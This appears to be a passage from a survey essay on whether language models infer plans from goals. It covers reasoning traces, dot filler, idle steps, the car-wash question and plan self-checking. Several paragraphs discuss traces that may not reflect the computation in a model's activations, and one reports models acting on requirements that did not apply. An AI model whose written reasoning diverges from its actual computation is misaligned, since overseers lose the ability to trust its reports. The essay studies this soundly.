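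The words of a trace also need not have their English meanings to carry an inference. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating them as carrying the intermediate state of a computation, which a reader may not be able to recover by reading them as English. If a model consistently used "red" to mean the blue block, for example, the trace would mislead a reader but could still carry the inference.

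### The case against reading traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens*, argue that people see reasoning in traces because traces look like human scratch work. Developers usually reward a model only for its final answer, so training doesn't directly push the trace to be true or relevant. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve answers. They say a trace can have a meaning people can interpret but need not, and that no one should trust an answer because its trace reads well.

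Some of their arguments are weak. They argue that when DeepSeek's R1 sometimes writes "aha", it has no internal state for the word to express, because writing it only adds one token to the text. But something in the activations made "aha" the likely next word, and that could have been a representation of a mistake. They also point out that an earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that retraining it to write readable English made its answers worse, but a sentence in two languages still has a meaning.

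Their experiments are better evidence. *Beyond Semantics* compares small maze-solving networks trained on different data. Some learned from mazes paired only with their solutions. Others also learned from traces of A* search, which list each square the search considers, with its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance to the goal. A third group learned from traces that the researchers had swapped between mazes, so each trace described a search through a different maze. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes of each kind for which each network wrote a valid path.

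| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Scattered walls | Same kind | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Scattered walls | Open caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace when they solved a maze, so the search in the text did not find the path. The researchers also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell at first, then rose again as the share of swapped traces approached 100%, so a consistent pattern seems to have helped more than a correct one.

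Reinforcement learning made valid traces less common among correct answers. The network trained on correct traces of mazes with scattered walls solved 56.2% of such mazes before reinforcement learning and 89.1% after. Among the mazes it solved, the share with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

These results show that a trace can help without describing the problem, but not that a network trained on correct traces ignores them. The researchers altered the training data, whereas testing whether a network ignores its trace would require altering the trace while the network is solving a maze. Their standard of validity is also strict, since a single illegal step makes a trace of several thousand tokens invalid even if the rest was useful. Even by that standard, 97.7% of the first network's correct paths came after a valid trace on corridor mazes like those in its training.

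The finding extends beyond networks trained from scratch. The researchers got largely consistent results when they further trained an existing language model, Qwen3 8B. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that question-answering language models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those trained on correct traces.

### Dots in place of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the words of a reasoning trace with dots. One task was to decide whether a list of numbers contains three whose digits in each position add up to a multiple of 10. The numbers 12, 34 and 64 qualify, for example, because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits. A small network failed at this on long lists when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy when it could write dots first. With dots, it also reached 94% on a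 second task, which involved pairs of disguised numbers.

Dots can help because the network does a new round of calculation at every token, whatever the token is, so it can check a different pair of numbers at each dot. But the network learned to use dots only when its training included written solutions that split the problem into independent sums. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't work. The commercial models that earlier researchers had tried, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

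Some larger models do answer better when filler, such as dots, is placed between the question and the answer, even without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 short chains of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asked for 3da − 79. The model answered 31% correctly without filler and 61% with it. Kimi K2 went from 18% to 36%. The researchers could read intermediate values, such as da = 81, from the activations at the dots, and these values helped to produce the answers. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a matching problem with a different intermediate value, DeepSeek V3's answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the other problem's answer.

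A trace could therefore read as one line of thought while the model carries out another in its activations. But Brauer and colleagues also found that written reasoning works differently from dots. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. We should expect this pattern if the model works out one step, writes it and goes on to the next, although it doesn't prove that later steps depend on what the earlier ones say.

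### Steps that make no difference

To find out which steps matter, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered them one at a time. They took a trace for a mathematics problem, slightly changed the numbers in one step, stopped the trace there and asked for the answer. The effect of the step is

effect = P(original answer | step intact) − P(original answer | step altered).

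They measured this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, because a step may look unnecessary just because the rest of the trace contains the same information. A step's score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are altered. The effects are 0.02 and 0.40, so the score is 0.21.

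On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but deleting the high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

A step with no effect on the answer may still have been part of a search. A planner working on the three blocks might try making "stack B on C" the last move, find that this doesn't work, and try something else. Deleting the failed attempt afterwards wouldn't change the plan. Failed attempts can't explain every idle step, since most of those that Zhao and colleagues found were intermediate calculations. But they may explain some, so we can't equate the share of idle steps with the share of fake reasoning.

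The steps that did score highly are good evidence that content matters. Zhao and colleagues changed a step's content but kept its form almost the same, and the model's answer changed. If the step had helped only by giving the model more tokens to calculate with, a different number should have worked equally well. It is unclear whether the same holds for a sentence such as "I first need A clear", because changing numbers suits arithmetic better than planning.

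### Jogging the memory

Kambhampati thinks that traces work by helping a model to retrieve. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he compares them to the words people mumble to jog their memory. It barely matters what the words are, though related ones may help. Kambhampati and colleagues put the idea more formally in their position paper. For a task T, there may be some extra text E such that

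P(the model solves T | T and E) > P(the model solves T | T alone),

and training teaches the model to write such text for itself. E could work by making the problem look more like ones in the training data. It wouldn't have to make sense to a person, and researchers have already found meaningless strings that get models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

With the three blocks, for example, a model that wrote "this is the Sussman anomaly" could become more likely to continue with the famous six steps, whether or not it had connected any of them to the goal. The hypothesis also explains why swapped traces and idle steps do so little harm. It explains Zhao and colleagues' high-scoring steps less well, because a memory cue that contains 47 should work about as well as one that contains 48.

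Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that describing the reasoning step by step is much harder for a language model than guessing the solution. For some problems, theory suggests that guessing is harder. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Pfau and colleagues explain that when a transformer answers immediately, this limits it to a class of problems called TC⁰, which computers can solve in a fixed number of stages by doing many operations at once. Finding out whether any route connects two points in a network is a basic planning problem that is thought to lie outside that class.

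Dots let the model do more calculations side by side, but they don remove this limit, because only a written step can pass a result back to the first layer. Once the model has written "A is clear", it reads those words as new input and starts again from there. With enough written steps, a transformer can solve problems that no reasonable number of dots would let it solve. So when a model reliably solves large problems of this kind, its trace must carry intermediate results, though possibly in a code that isn't plain English. The theory doesn't show that a model needs its trace for problems small enough to fit within its layers, such as the one with three blocks.

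Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, accepts that written steps make a model strictly more powerful but denies that it reasons. He describes a language model as a Markov process, in which the current text fixes the probabilities of the next token, and attributes any logical consistency to regularities in the training data. This description doesn't exclude means-end inference, because whether a system performs it depends on how the system gets from one state to the next. Backward search can also be written as a Markov process, since its next list of required facts depends only on its current list and the alternatives it still has to try.

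Both views could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more text when random strings replaced the names in a planning problem. A model that uses its trace to work through the rules would need more text to keep track of unfamiliar strings, but a model that uses its trace to help it remember might also need more text. Researchers may not be seeing the original trace. Corrêa and colleagues state that Gemini models provide access to their reasoning tokens, whereas Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw text.

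### Are the negative findings out of date?

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results on long puzzles were wrong and came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may well be right about the puzzles, since later models produce much longer plans.

His reply is less effective against the work on traces. Zhao and colleagues' tests included open models much newer than the ones Apple used, and idle steps were still common in them, although the larger models generally had fewer. Hidden calculation over dots has become easier to find in recent models. The maze networks show what a trace can do without meaning anything. They were never meant to represent the best models, so better models don't change that result.

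Bubeck also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone can look at the chain of thought behind its best-known mathematical result. According to Quanta Magazine, the published version is a summary that two experts rewrote with the help of another OpenAI model. Nobody outside the company can edit a sentence in the original chain of thought and see whether the proof changes.

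### Solutions that nobody had found

That result concerns a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946: among *n* points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A suitably scaled square grid gives about

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent shrinks towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies.

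A model can't retrieve a whole solution that nobody has written down. Kambhampati answers that it can absorb many examples of reasoning steps and stitch them together into something plausible, which can then be verified. The mathematicians who checked the proof give this some support. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace many of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Tim Gowers, one of them, suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". Thomas Bloom credits the model with unusual patience and a wide knowledge of techniques, and calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's.

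But the pieces had to fit together, with each one meeting a need that the previous one created, much as unstacking C meets the need for A to be clear. If shifting a set of points by one unit in some direction moves most of them onto other points in the set, that shift produces many pairs one unit apart, so the proof needs a set with many such shifts. Number systems richer than the one behind the square grid supply these shifts. As the systems grow, however, a quantity called the discriminant can grow too, which reduces the number of pairs. The proof therefore needs a sequence of ever larger systems whose discriminants don't grow too fast, and a construction from the 1960s, the infinite class field tower, provides one.

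Combining techniques without regard to what each one contributes would leave as many possibilities to try as blind search, so the model must have had some way to narrow the choice. It could have learned which techniques tend to go together, but the use of ever larger number systems was new to this problem. At least for that step, it seems a better explanation that the model worked out what the construction still lacked. In its chain of thought, the model suggests that complicated algebraic arrangements might provide counterexamples, and just afterwards writes "Number fields deserve a closer look". Its stated reason for choosing one type of tower over another is that the alternative might have "nuisances". Alon and colleagues find the alternative slightly simpler, so the model probably wasn't copying the most convenient version of a known argument. These remarks look like means-end inference,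 but nobody has shown that they caused the model's choices.

Verification doesn't make a process any less inferential. A planner that generates many candidates and keeps one because it reaches the goal is doing forward search, which can meet the four conditions. Anthropic describes such a process in an account of how an unreleased version of Claude found a new bound while working on the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem about prime numbers. Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, so producing plausible ideas was clearly not enough. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran thousands of numerical checks. If Claude used the failed checks to decide what to try next, it was choosing means by their results. If it only kept producing ideas until one passed, the checks were mostly responsible for the result.

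The argument from novelty is stronger still for the 3-SAT problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Researchers widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in October 2026 without human input. The result also has a version in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. No training text could have contained a working algorithm that the field believed impossible. This is strong evidence that the model did more than retrieve, but doesn't show whether the inference happened in its written text or in its activations.

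Text has a clearer role when a model works in separate rounds. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, on the unit-distance problem. Over 15 rounds, the system independently reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. It passed partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next as notes. A model's activations don't survive from one session to another, so in later rounds the model could learn what had failed only from these notes.

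## Why do models miss obvious requirements of everyday goals?

In February 2026, someone posted a question on the social network Mastodon asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash their car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

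The chatbots missed a precondition, which is easy to see if we write the problem out as a planning domain.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true |
|---|---|---|
| walk to the car wash | you at home | you at the car wash |
| drive to the car wash | you and the car at home | you and the car at the car wash |
| wash the car | you and the car at the car wash | car clean |

Backward search from "car clean" puts "car at the car wash" on its list, and only driving supplies it. The distance plays no part.

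For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question ten times that month. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three of Google's Gemini models. Another 33 were never right. The usual reason given for a wrong answer was that walking such a short distance saves fuel. The reasoning behind some right answers was no better. In one, Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution.

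### Preconditions that nobody states

A PDDL file lists every precondition the planner has to satisfy, but everyday language leaves most preconditions unstated. For example, the car wash must be open, its water must be on, and the road must be clear. Nobody could list every such condition in the real world, which the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. People cope with it by assuming that nothing unusual will stop them unless they have a reason to think otherwise.

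The qualification problem helps to explain a reversal. Early language models seemed good at everyday plans but failed formal ones. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to plan household tasks such as making breakfast. Human raters judged 77.9% of its plans correct, compared with 70.1% of plans written by people. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' formal problems. GPT-5 solved more than half of them, yet in Wunderlich's test it recommended walking to the car wash three times out of ten.

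The early success was less impressive than it seemed. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's household plans would run in a simulated home, which rejected any plan that took milk from the fridge without first opening the fridge. Many plans failed just because the simulator couldn't interpret their wording. But Huang and colleagues also found that raters sometimes overlooked missing steps, as when a smaller model's whole plan for going to sleep was "Go to bed". The comparison with people was also uneven, because people had to build their plans from a fixed list of actions.

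In 2022, readers could fill in whatever a household plan left out, and in a formal problem, the task file states the requirements. But in the car-wash question, the choice between walking and driving depends on a requirement the model has to supply itself.

Some unstated requirements are additional goals rather than preconditions for the stated one. Someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space also wants to keep any file that has no backup. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios of this kind, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often assistants fail in ordinary use.

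The qualification problem can't be the whole explanation, though. It concerns the endless list of things that might go wrong, and a planner should ignore most of them because they are remote possibilities, like a burst water main. But having the car at the car wash is the first requirement for washing it there, so we still need to know why models miss it.

### The pull of a short distance

One possibility is that models follow a familiar script, in which a short distance means walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For each distance *d* they measured

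*s*(*d*) = log P(walk) − log P(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. If the need to bring the car controlled the answer, *s* would stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the two curves had much the same shape, with the car-wash curve somewhat lower:

*s*(car wash, *d*) ≈ *s*(coffee, *d*) + δ, where δ is negative.

Qwen3-32B, for example, began to favour driving to the coffee shop once it was 5 kilometres away, and to the car wash once it was 2 kilometres away. The purpose of the trip therefore made some difference, but the model still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

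GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but the purpose of the trip influenced this model no more than it did most of the other models. It got the answer right because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. When Wunderlich asked the same model to give a reason with its answer, it was right once in ten attempts.

This test measures a model's immediate preference, because Li and colleagues scored the two answers without letting the model write anything first. In July 2026 they also tested ten models on 100 pairs of everyday questions, letting those that normally write before answering do so. The first question in each pair had an unstated requirement, which a small change removed in the second. For instance, if a lamp replaces a couch, the object is no longer too heavy to carry. A model that always chose the cautious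 option would get the first questions right and the second ones wrong.

The table gives results for six of the models. The last column covers only questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be at the destination.

| | Met the requirement when it applied | Acted as if it applied when it didn't | Met it when something had to be at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
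| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in Corrêa and colleagues' formal tests, never missed a requirement of the car-wash kind. The gap between formal and everyday planning had mostly closed for this model, although the fame of the original question may have helped. GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of these requirements. On average, the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

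All ten models also acted on requirements that didn't apply, and did so more often than they missed requirements that did. This error is also part of the qualification problem, because a planner has to know which possible obstacles to ignore. Some of the right answers in the first column therefore probably came from caution, not from an inference about what the goal required. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense puzzles, can't separate caution from inference in this way because it scores each puzzle alone. It reports that the best of eight models got 80.3% right, and attributes errors to habits that usually work rather than to missing knowledge.

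### Knowledge that models don't apply

A model may know that the car has to be there and fail to use this knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* by testing 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions. Each question is a request for help with something impossible, surrounded by irrelevant detail. One person plans to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. Another wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect. To answer correctly, a model has to point out the problem and decline to do the calculation.

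Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of questions, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30%. To expose failures, Wu and colleagues tried each candidate question on strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if a model failed. When a model avoided the trap in a naturally worded question, they had another model disguise the trap better. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use. Some questions also read like school exercises, where people normally accept a silly premise and do the calculation.

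Models often noticed the trap and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all questions. Wu and colleagues also report 86.2% for this model, but that figure excludes every case in which it noticed the trap and refused. With those cases included, GLM-5.1 noticed the trap early in about 71% of questions and went ahead in about three-fifths of them. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed early almost as often, in about 68% of questions, but went ahead in only a fifth of them. GLM-5.1 scored 27.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 54.8%, mostly because GLM-5.1 went ahead more often after noticing the trap.

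Wu and colleagues then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but complied anyway. They removed the story and the numbers and asked only whether the central claim was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of these cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the original framing had suppressed knowledge the models possessed. That fits these cases, but the models had already shown the knowledge by noticing the trap, so the result is weak evidence about the cases where they never noticed it.

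Wu and colleagues began every question with an instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions met the task's basic requirements. This raised GLM-5.1's score from 25.9% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The instruction contained no facts about particular tasks, so the models must already have had the knowledge behind these gains. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so we can't tell whether the instruction would also make models object to feasible tasks.

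Li and colleagues' pairs can reveal that problem. When the researchers asked four models to list the necessary conditions for the goal before answering, none became significantly better at telling when a requirement applied, and GPT-5.4 became about five percentage points more likely to act on a requirement that didn't apply.

### Stating the task first

Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts meant to fix the car-wash answer, running 20 trials of each. With no added prompt, the model never recommended driving. When a structured prompt told it to write out the situation, task, action and result, it got 17 trials right. When it was instead given facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, it got only six right. With the structured prompt, these facts and some further background, it got all 20 right.

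In all 17 successes with the structured prompt alone, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it had focused on the person. Writing the goal down may have brought the missing precondition into the text, where the model could use it. But Jo didn't edit the task statements, so the wording may instead have reflected a choice the model had already made.

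The knowledge was clearly available. When the model recommended walking without any added prompt, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected its answer in 19 of 20 cases. The question was a strong hint, but it added no new information about car washes.

The benefit can disappear when the structured prompt is part of a longer one. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials of a larger test with the structured prompt. But when the same structure was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user's profile and six of 20 with another's.

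Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it reasoned. In one response from a separate manual test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the car had to be driven there. But in the 20 trials with no right answers, the model never mentioned that the car had to be there, so the reasoning was usually missing, not just late. The long prompt also told the model to answer as a job candidate. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the structured prompt, so we can't say how much the structure had helped it.

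Models can miss a requirement they know about when a familiar script suggests a different answer. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, they generally know that the car has to be there, but the short distance favours walking strongly enough to outweigh that knowledge. This happens more in everyday questions than in formal ones because everyday questions rarely state every precondition of an action (the qualification problem), while a formal task file lists them.

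### Failures and slips

Most of these failures concern whether the link between means and end determines the model's choice. A model that explains why an open funnel can't carry sand and then calculates the number of trips has represented the link but hasn't used it in its answer. It may be serving another end, such as doing what the user asked. In the distance tests, the purpose of the trip influenced the choice somewhat, but not enough to settle it. A model that still acts on a requirement after someone has removed it has failed to adjust its choice when the link changed. A model that deletes files without checking for backups may instead have failed to represent one of the user's ends.

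People can also know a requirement and fail to act on it. Someone may drive to the post office and find that they left the parcel at home. When the company Rapidata put the car-wash question to 10,000 people for Wunderlich's test, 71.5% chose driving, about the same as GPT-5's seven out of ten. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so some of those who didn't choose driving may have answered carelessly.

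One wrong answer about a car wash doesn't show that a model can't infer means from ends, just as forgetting a parcel doesn't show that a person can't. Even ten wrong answers to the same question may be weaker evidence than they seem, since a person with no memory of the earlier attempts might also make the same mistake each time. Failure across many different questions is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues included a question only if at least four of five raters agreed on the answer. GPT-5.4 still missed more than half of the requirements that something be at the destination, which is too regular a failure to call a slip.

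## Can models tell whether their own plans reach the goal?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash, Jo asked how the car would get washed, and the model nearly always corrected its answer. A planner that checked its own plan with this question wouldn't have needed Jo to ask it. Answering the question means working out what each step requires and achieves, which a planner also needs to know to infer a plan from a goal. A planner that can't tell whether its own steps reach the goal therefore seems not to understand how those steps lead to it.

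Checking a classical plan is also easier than finding one. A checker goes through the plan once, so its running time grows in proportion to the plan's length. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that finding a plan is PSPACE-complete in general, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

Suppose we delete "put down C" from the six-step plan for the three blocks. The check takes two lines.

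| Facts that hold | Next action | Do its preconditions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty | unstack C from A | Yes |
| holding C; A and B on the table; A and B clear | pick up B | No, because the hand isn't empty |

If we delete the last step instead, every remaining action still works, but the plan ends with A in the hand rather than on B. A checker has to look for both kinds of fault.

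A planner that uses the rules should usually be better at checking plans than at writing them, because checking usually takes less computation. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argue that this may not hold for a model doing approximate retrieval, because its success depends on what it has absorbed and not on how much computation a task takes. Such a model might write a valid plan and then fail to recognise it as valid. Blocksworld is a poor test of this difference, though, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal stacks, which makes planning almost as easy as checking.

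### GPT-4 as its own critic

Kambhampati's group first tested self-critique in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 wrote plans for 100 Blocksworld problems, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 to judge each plan and explain any fault. GPT-4 kept trying each problem until it approved a plan or had made 15 attempts. It solved 40 problems without critique, 55 with its own critique, and 88 when the validator VAL checked the plans instead.

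GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. This makes it look as if GPT-4 approved almost anything, but the loop stopped as soon as it approved a plan, so nearly every final plan was bound to be an approved one. The loop ran for about three and a half rounds on average, which means that GPT-4 had also rejected many plans along the way. Stechly and colleagues later gave it 500 Blocksworld plans to judge. It approved 64 of the 345 invalid ones and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones. (They also report an overall accuracy of 71.8%, which is lower than these counts imply.)

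Stechly and colleagues ran the loop on three more tasks, with 100 problems in each. Mystery Blocksworld has misleading names. In the Game of 24, the task is to make 24 from four numbers, and in graph colouring it is to colour points so that no two connected points match. The last two columns show the results with a correct checker instead of GPT-4 as the critic. In one version the checker named the first error, and in the other GPT-4 got 15 fresh attempts with no feedback.

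| | GPT-4 alone | Own critique | Correct checker names the first error | Correct checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |

Self-critique lowered success in every domain tested except ordinary Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers in graph colouring and 100 of 103 valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld, then went on to worse answers. This suggests that GPT-4 was not applying the rules, because checking a colouring only requires comparing the colours at the two ends of each edge.

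In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 19 more problems when told the first error in its plan than when it made fresh attempts. It could often repair a plan once it had a correct report of the error, but it was much worse at producing that report. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly mattered, but this is true only of Mystery Blocksworld and graph colouring, where fresh attempts did about as well.

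### Checking one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got far larger gains from self-critique in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, using models from October 2024 that had no reasoning training. They prompted the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, and write out whether they held and what state resulted. This is the check we did by hand above.

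On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%, and combining five critiques of each plan by vote raised it to 89.3%. Replacing the model's critiques with a perfect checker raised accuracy to only 91.5%. With a critique prompt that contained no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%.

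Most of the gain from self-critique came from the checking procedure in the prompt. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique with the full instructions raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 55.7% to 79.5%. Removing the rules of Blocksworld from the critique prompt lowered the final score to 74.4%. When Bohnet and colleagues also removed the numbered procedure and the instruction to verify each action, and asked only for a chain of thought about the plan, self-critique raised the score by about one percentage point. Gemini could check its plans but mostly didn't do so properly unless told how. Although the researchers supplied the method, the model still had to work out whether each precondition held in a plan it had just written.

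Later models need less help judging plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify plans from PlanBench as valid or invalid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected about a third of the valid plans. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time.

The ranking of checking among planning skills has also changed. Checking was GPT-4o's weakest skill, at 52.5%, in *ACPBench* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about planning. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues used a harder successor in which models write their own answers. Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning in writing, got 93.1% of the checking questions right. It did worse at predicting the state after an action (76.2%) and at listing every action possible in a given state (39.2%), probably because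 those answers have to be complete, whereas a check concerns only the facts that the plan relies on.

The same model scored 56.9% on questions about which facts could ever come true and 6.9% on questions about which actions could ever become possible. Both kinds of question require a search through many states. Checking well and searching badly is consistent with a planner that uses the rules but can't explore very far. This contrast is better evidence than GPT-5's score on checking, because GPT-5 checked plans for PlanBench problems, which were much smaller than the planning problems it often failed.

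A model's activations may also indicate an error that its stated verdict misses. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict from Qwen3.5 models' activations whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, averaged over model sizes and tasks, compared with 50% for the models' own verdicts. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also reports that a simple probe could distinguish valid from invalid actions using the activations of language models trained on plans. Neither result shows that the models use this information when they plan.

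Self-critique still fails with some older models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) evaluated GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each as agents that acted step by step. A single impossible action ended the attempt. In some trials, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it was taken, but impossible actions still ended 66% of attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the reviewer. The reviewer saw only what the agent had seen, not the state itself, so it could easily share the agent's mistakes about that state.

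### Losing track of the state

To correct a plan, a model must predict what a single action does, find the step that fails, and change the plan so that it works. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Finding the failing step in a long plan is harder than predicting one action because mistakes about the state carry over to later steps.

Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024), in *What's the Plan?*, asked seven models to describe the state after a sequence of actions. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, succeeded 69% of the time. Across the models, success fell by about 80% as the sequences grew from one action to seven. In typical wrong answers, a ball was both in the robot's gripper and in a room, or a door was still locked after the robot had unlocked it.

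Errors of this kind can end a plan early. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan could be executed on average, while the plans from a classical planner averaged 8.4 actions. The figure doesn't mean that most of the actions were bad, because the count stops at the first failure. If each action in an eight-step plan independently has a chance *q* of being executable, the expected number before the first failure is

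*q* + *q*² + … + *q*⁸,

which is about 2.7 when *q* is 0.75. So the models could have got three actions in four right and still produced roughly this result.

One failed plan, from Qwen-Coder, began by unstacking A from C, although the block on C was B. The plan works if we swap A and B throughout and drop two unnecessary steps. Filling in a template with the wrong names or misreading the starting position would produce this mistake. In either case, checking the first precondition would have caught it.

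The average of 2.65 doesn't describe stronger models. In Goebel and Zips's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's plans had an average of 16.69 actions, of which an average of 11.34 could be executed. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A model that didn't correct itself would need to get each step right 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of writing such a plan. GPT-5 must have kept track of the state very reliably, corrected its mistakes, or followed a repeating pattern that kept the preconditions true.

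A network can sometimes check a plan without working out each state in turn. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, show that in many domains counting is enough. For any fact, such as "hand empty", compute

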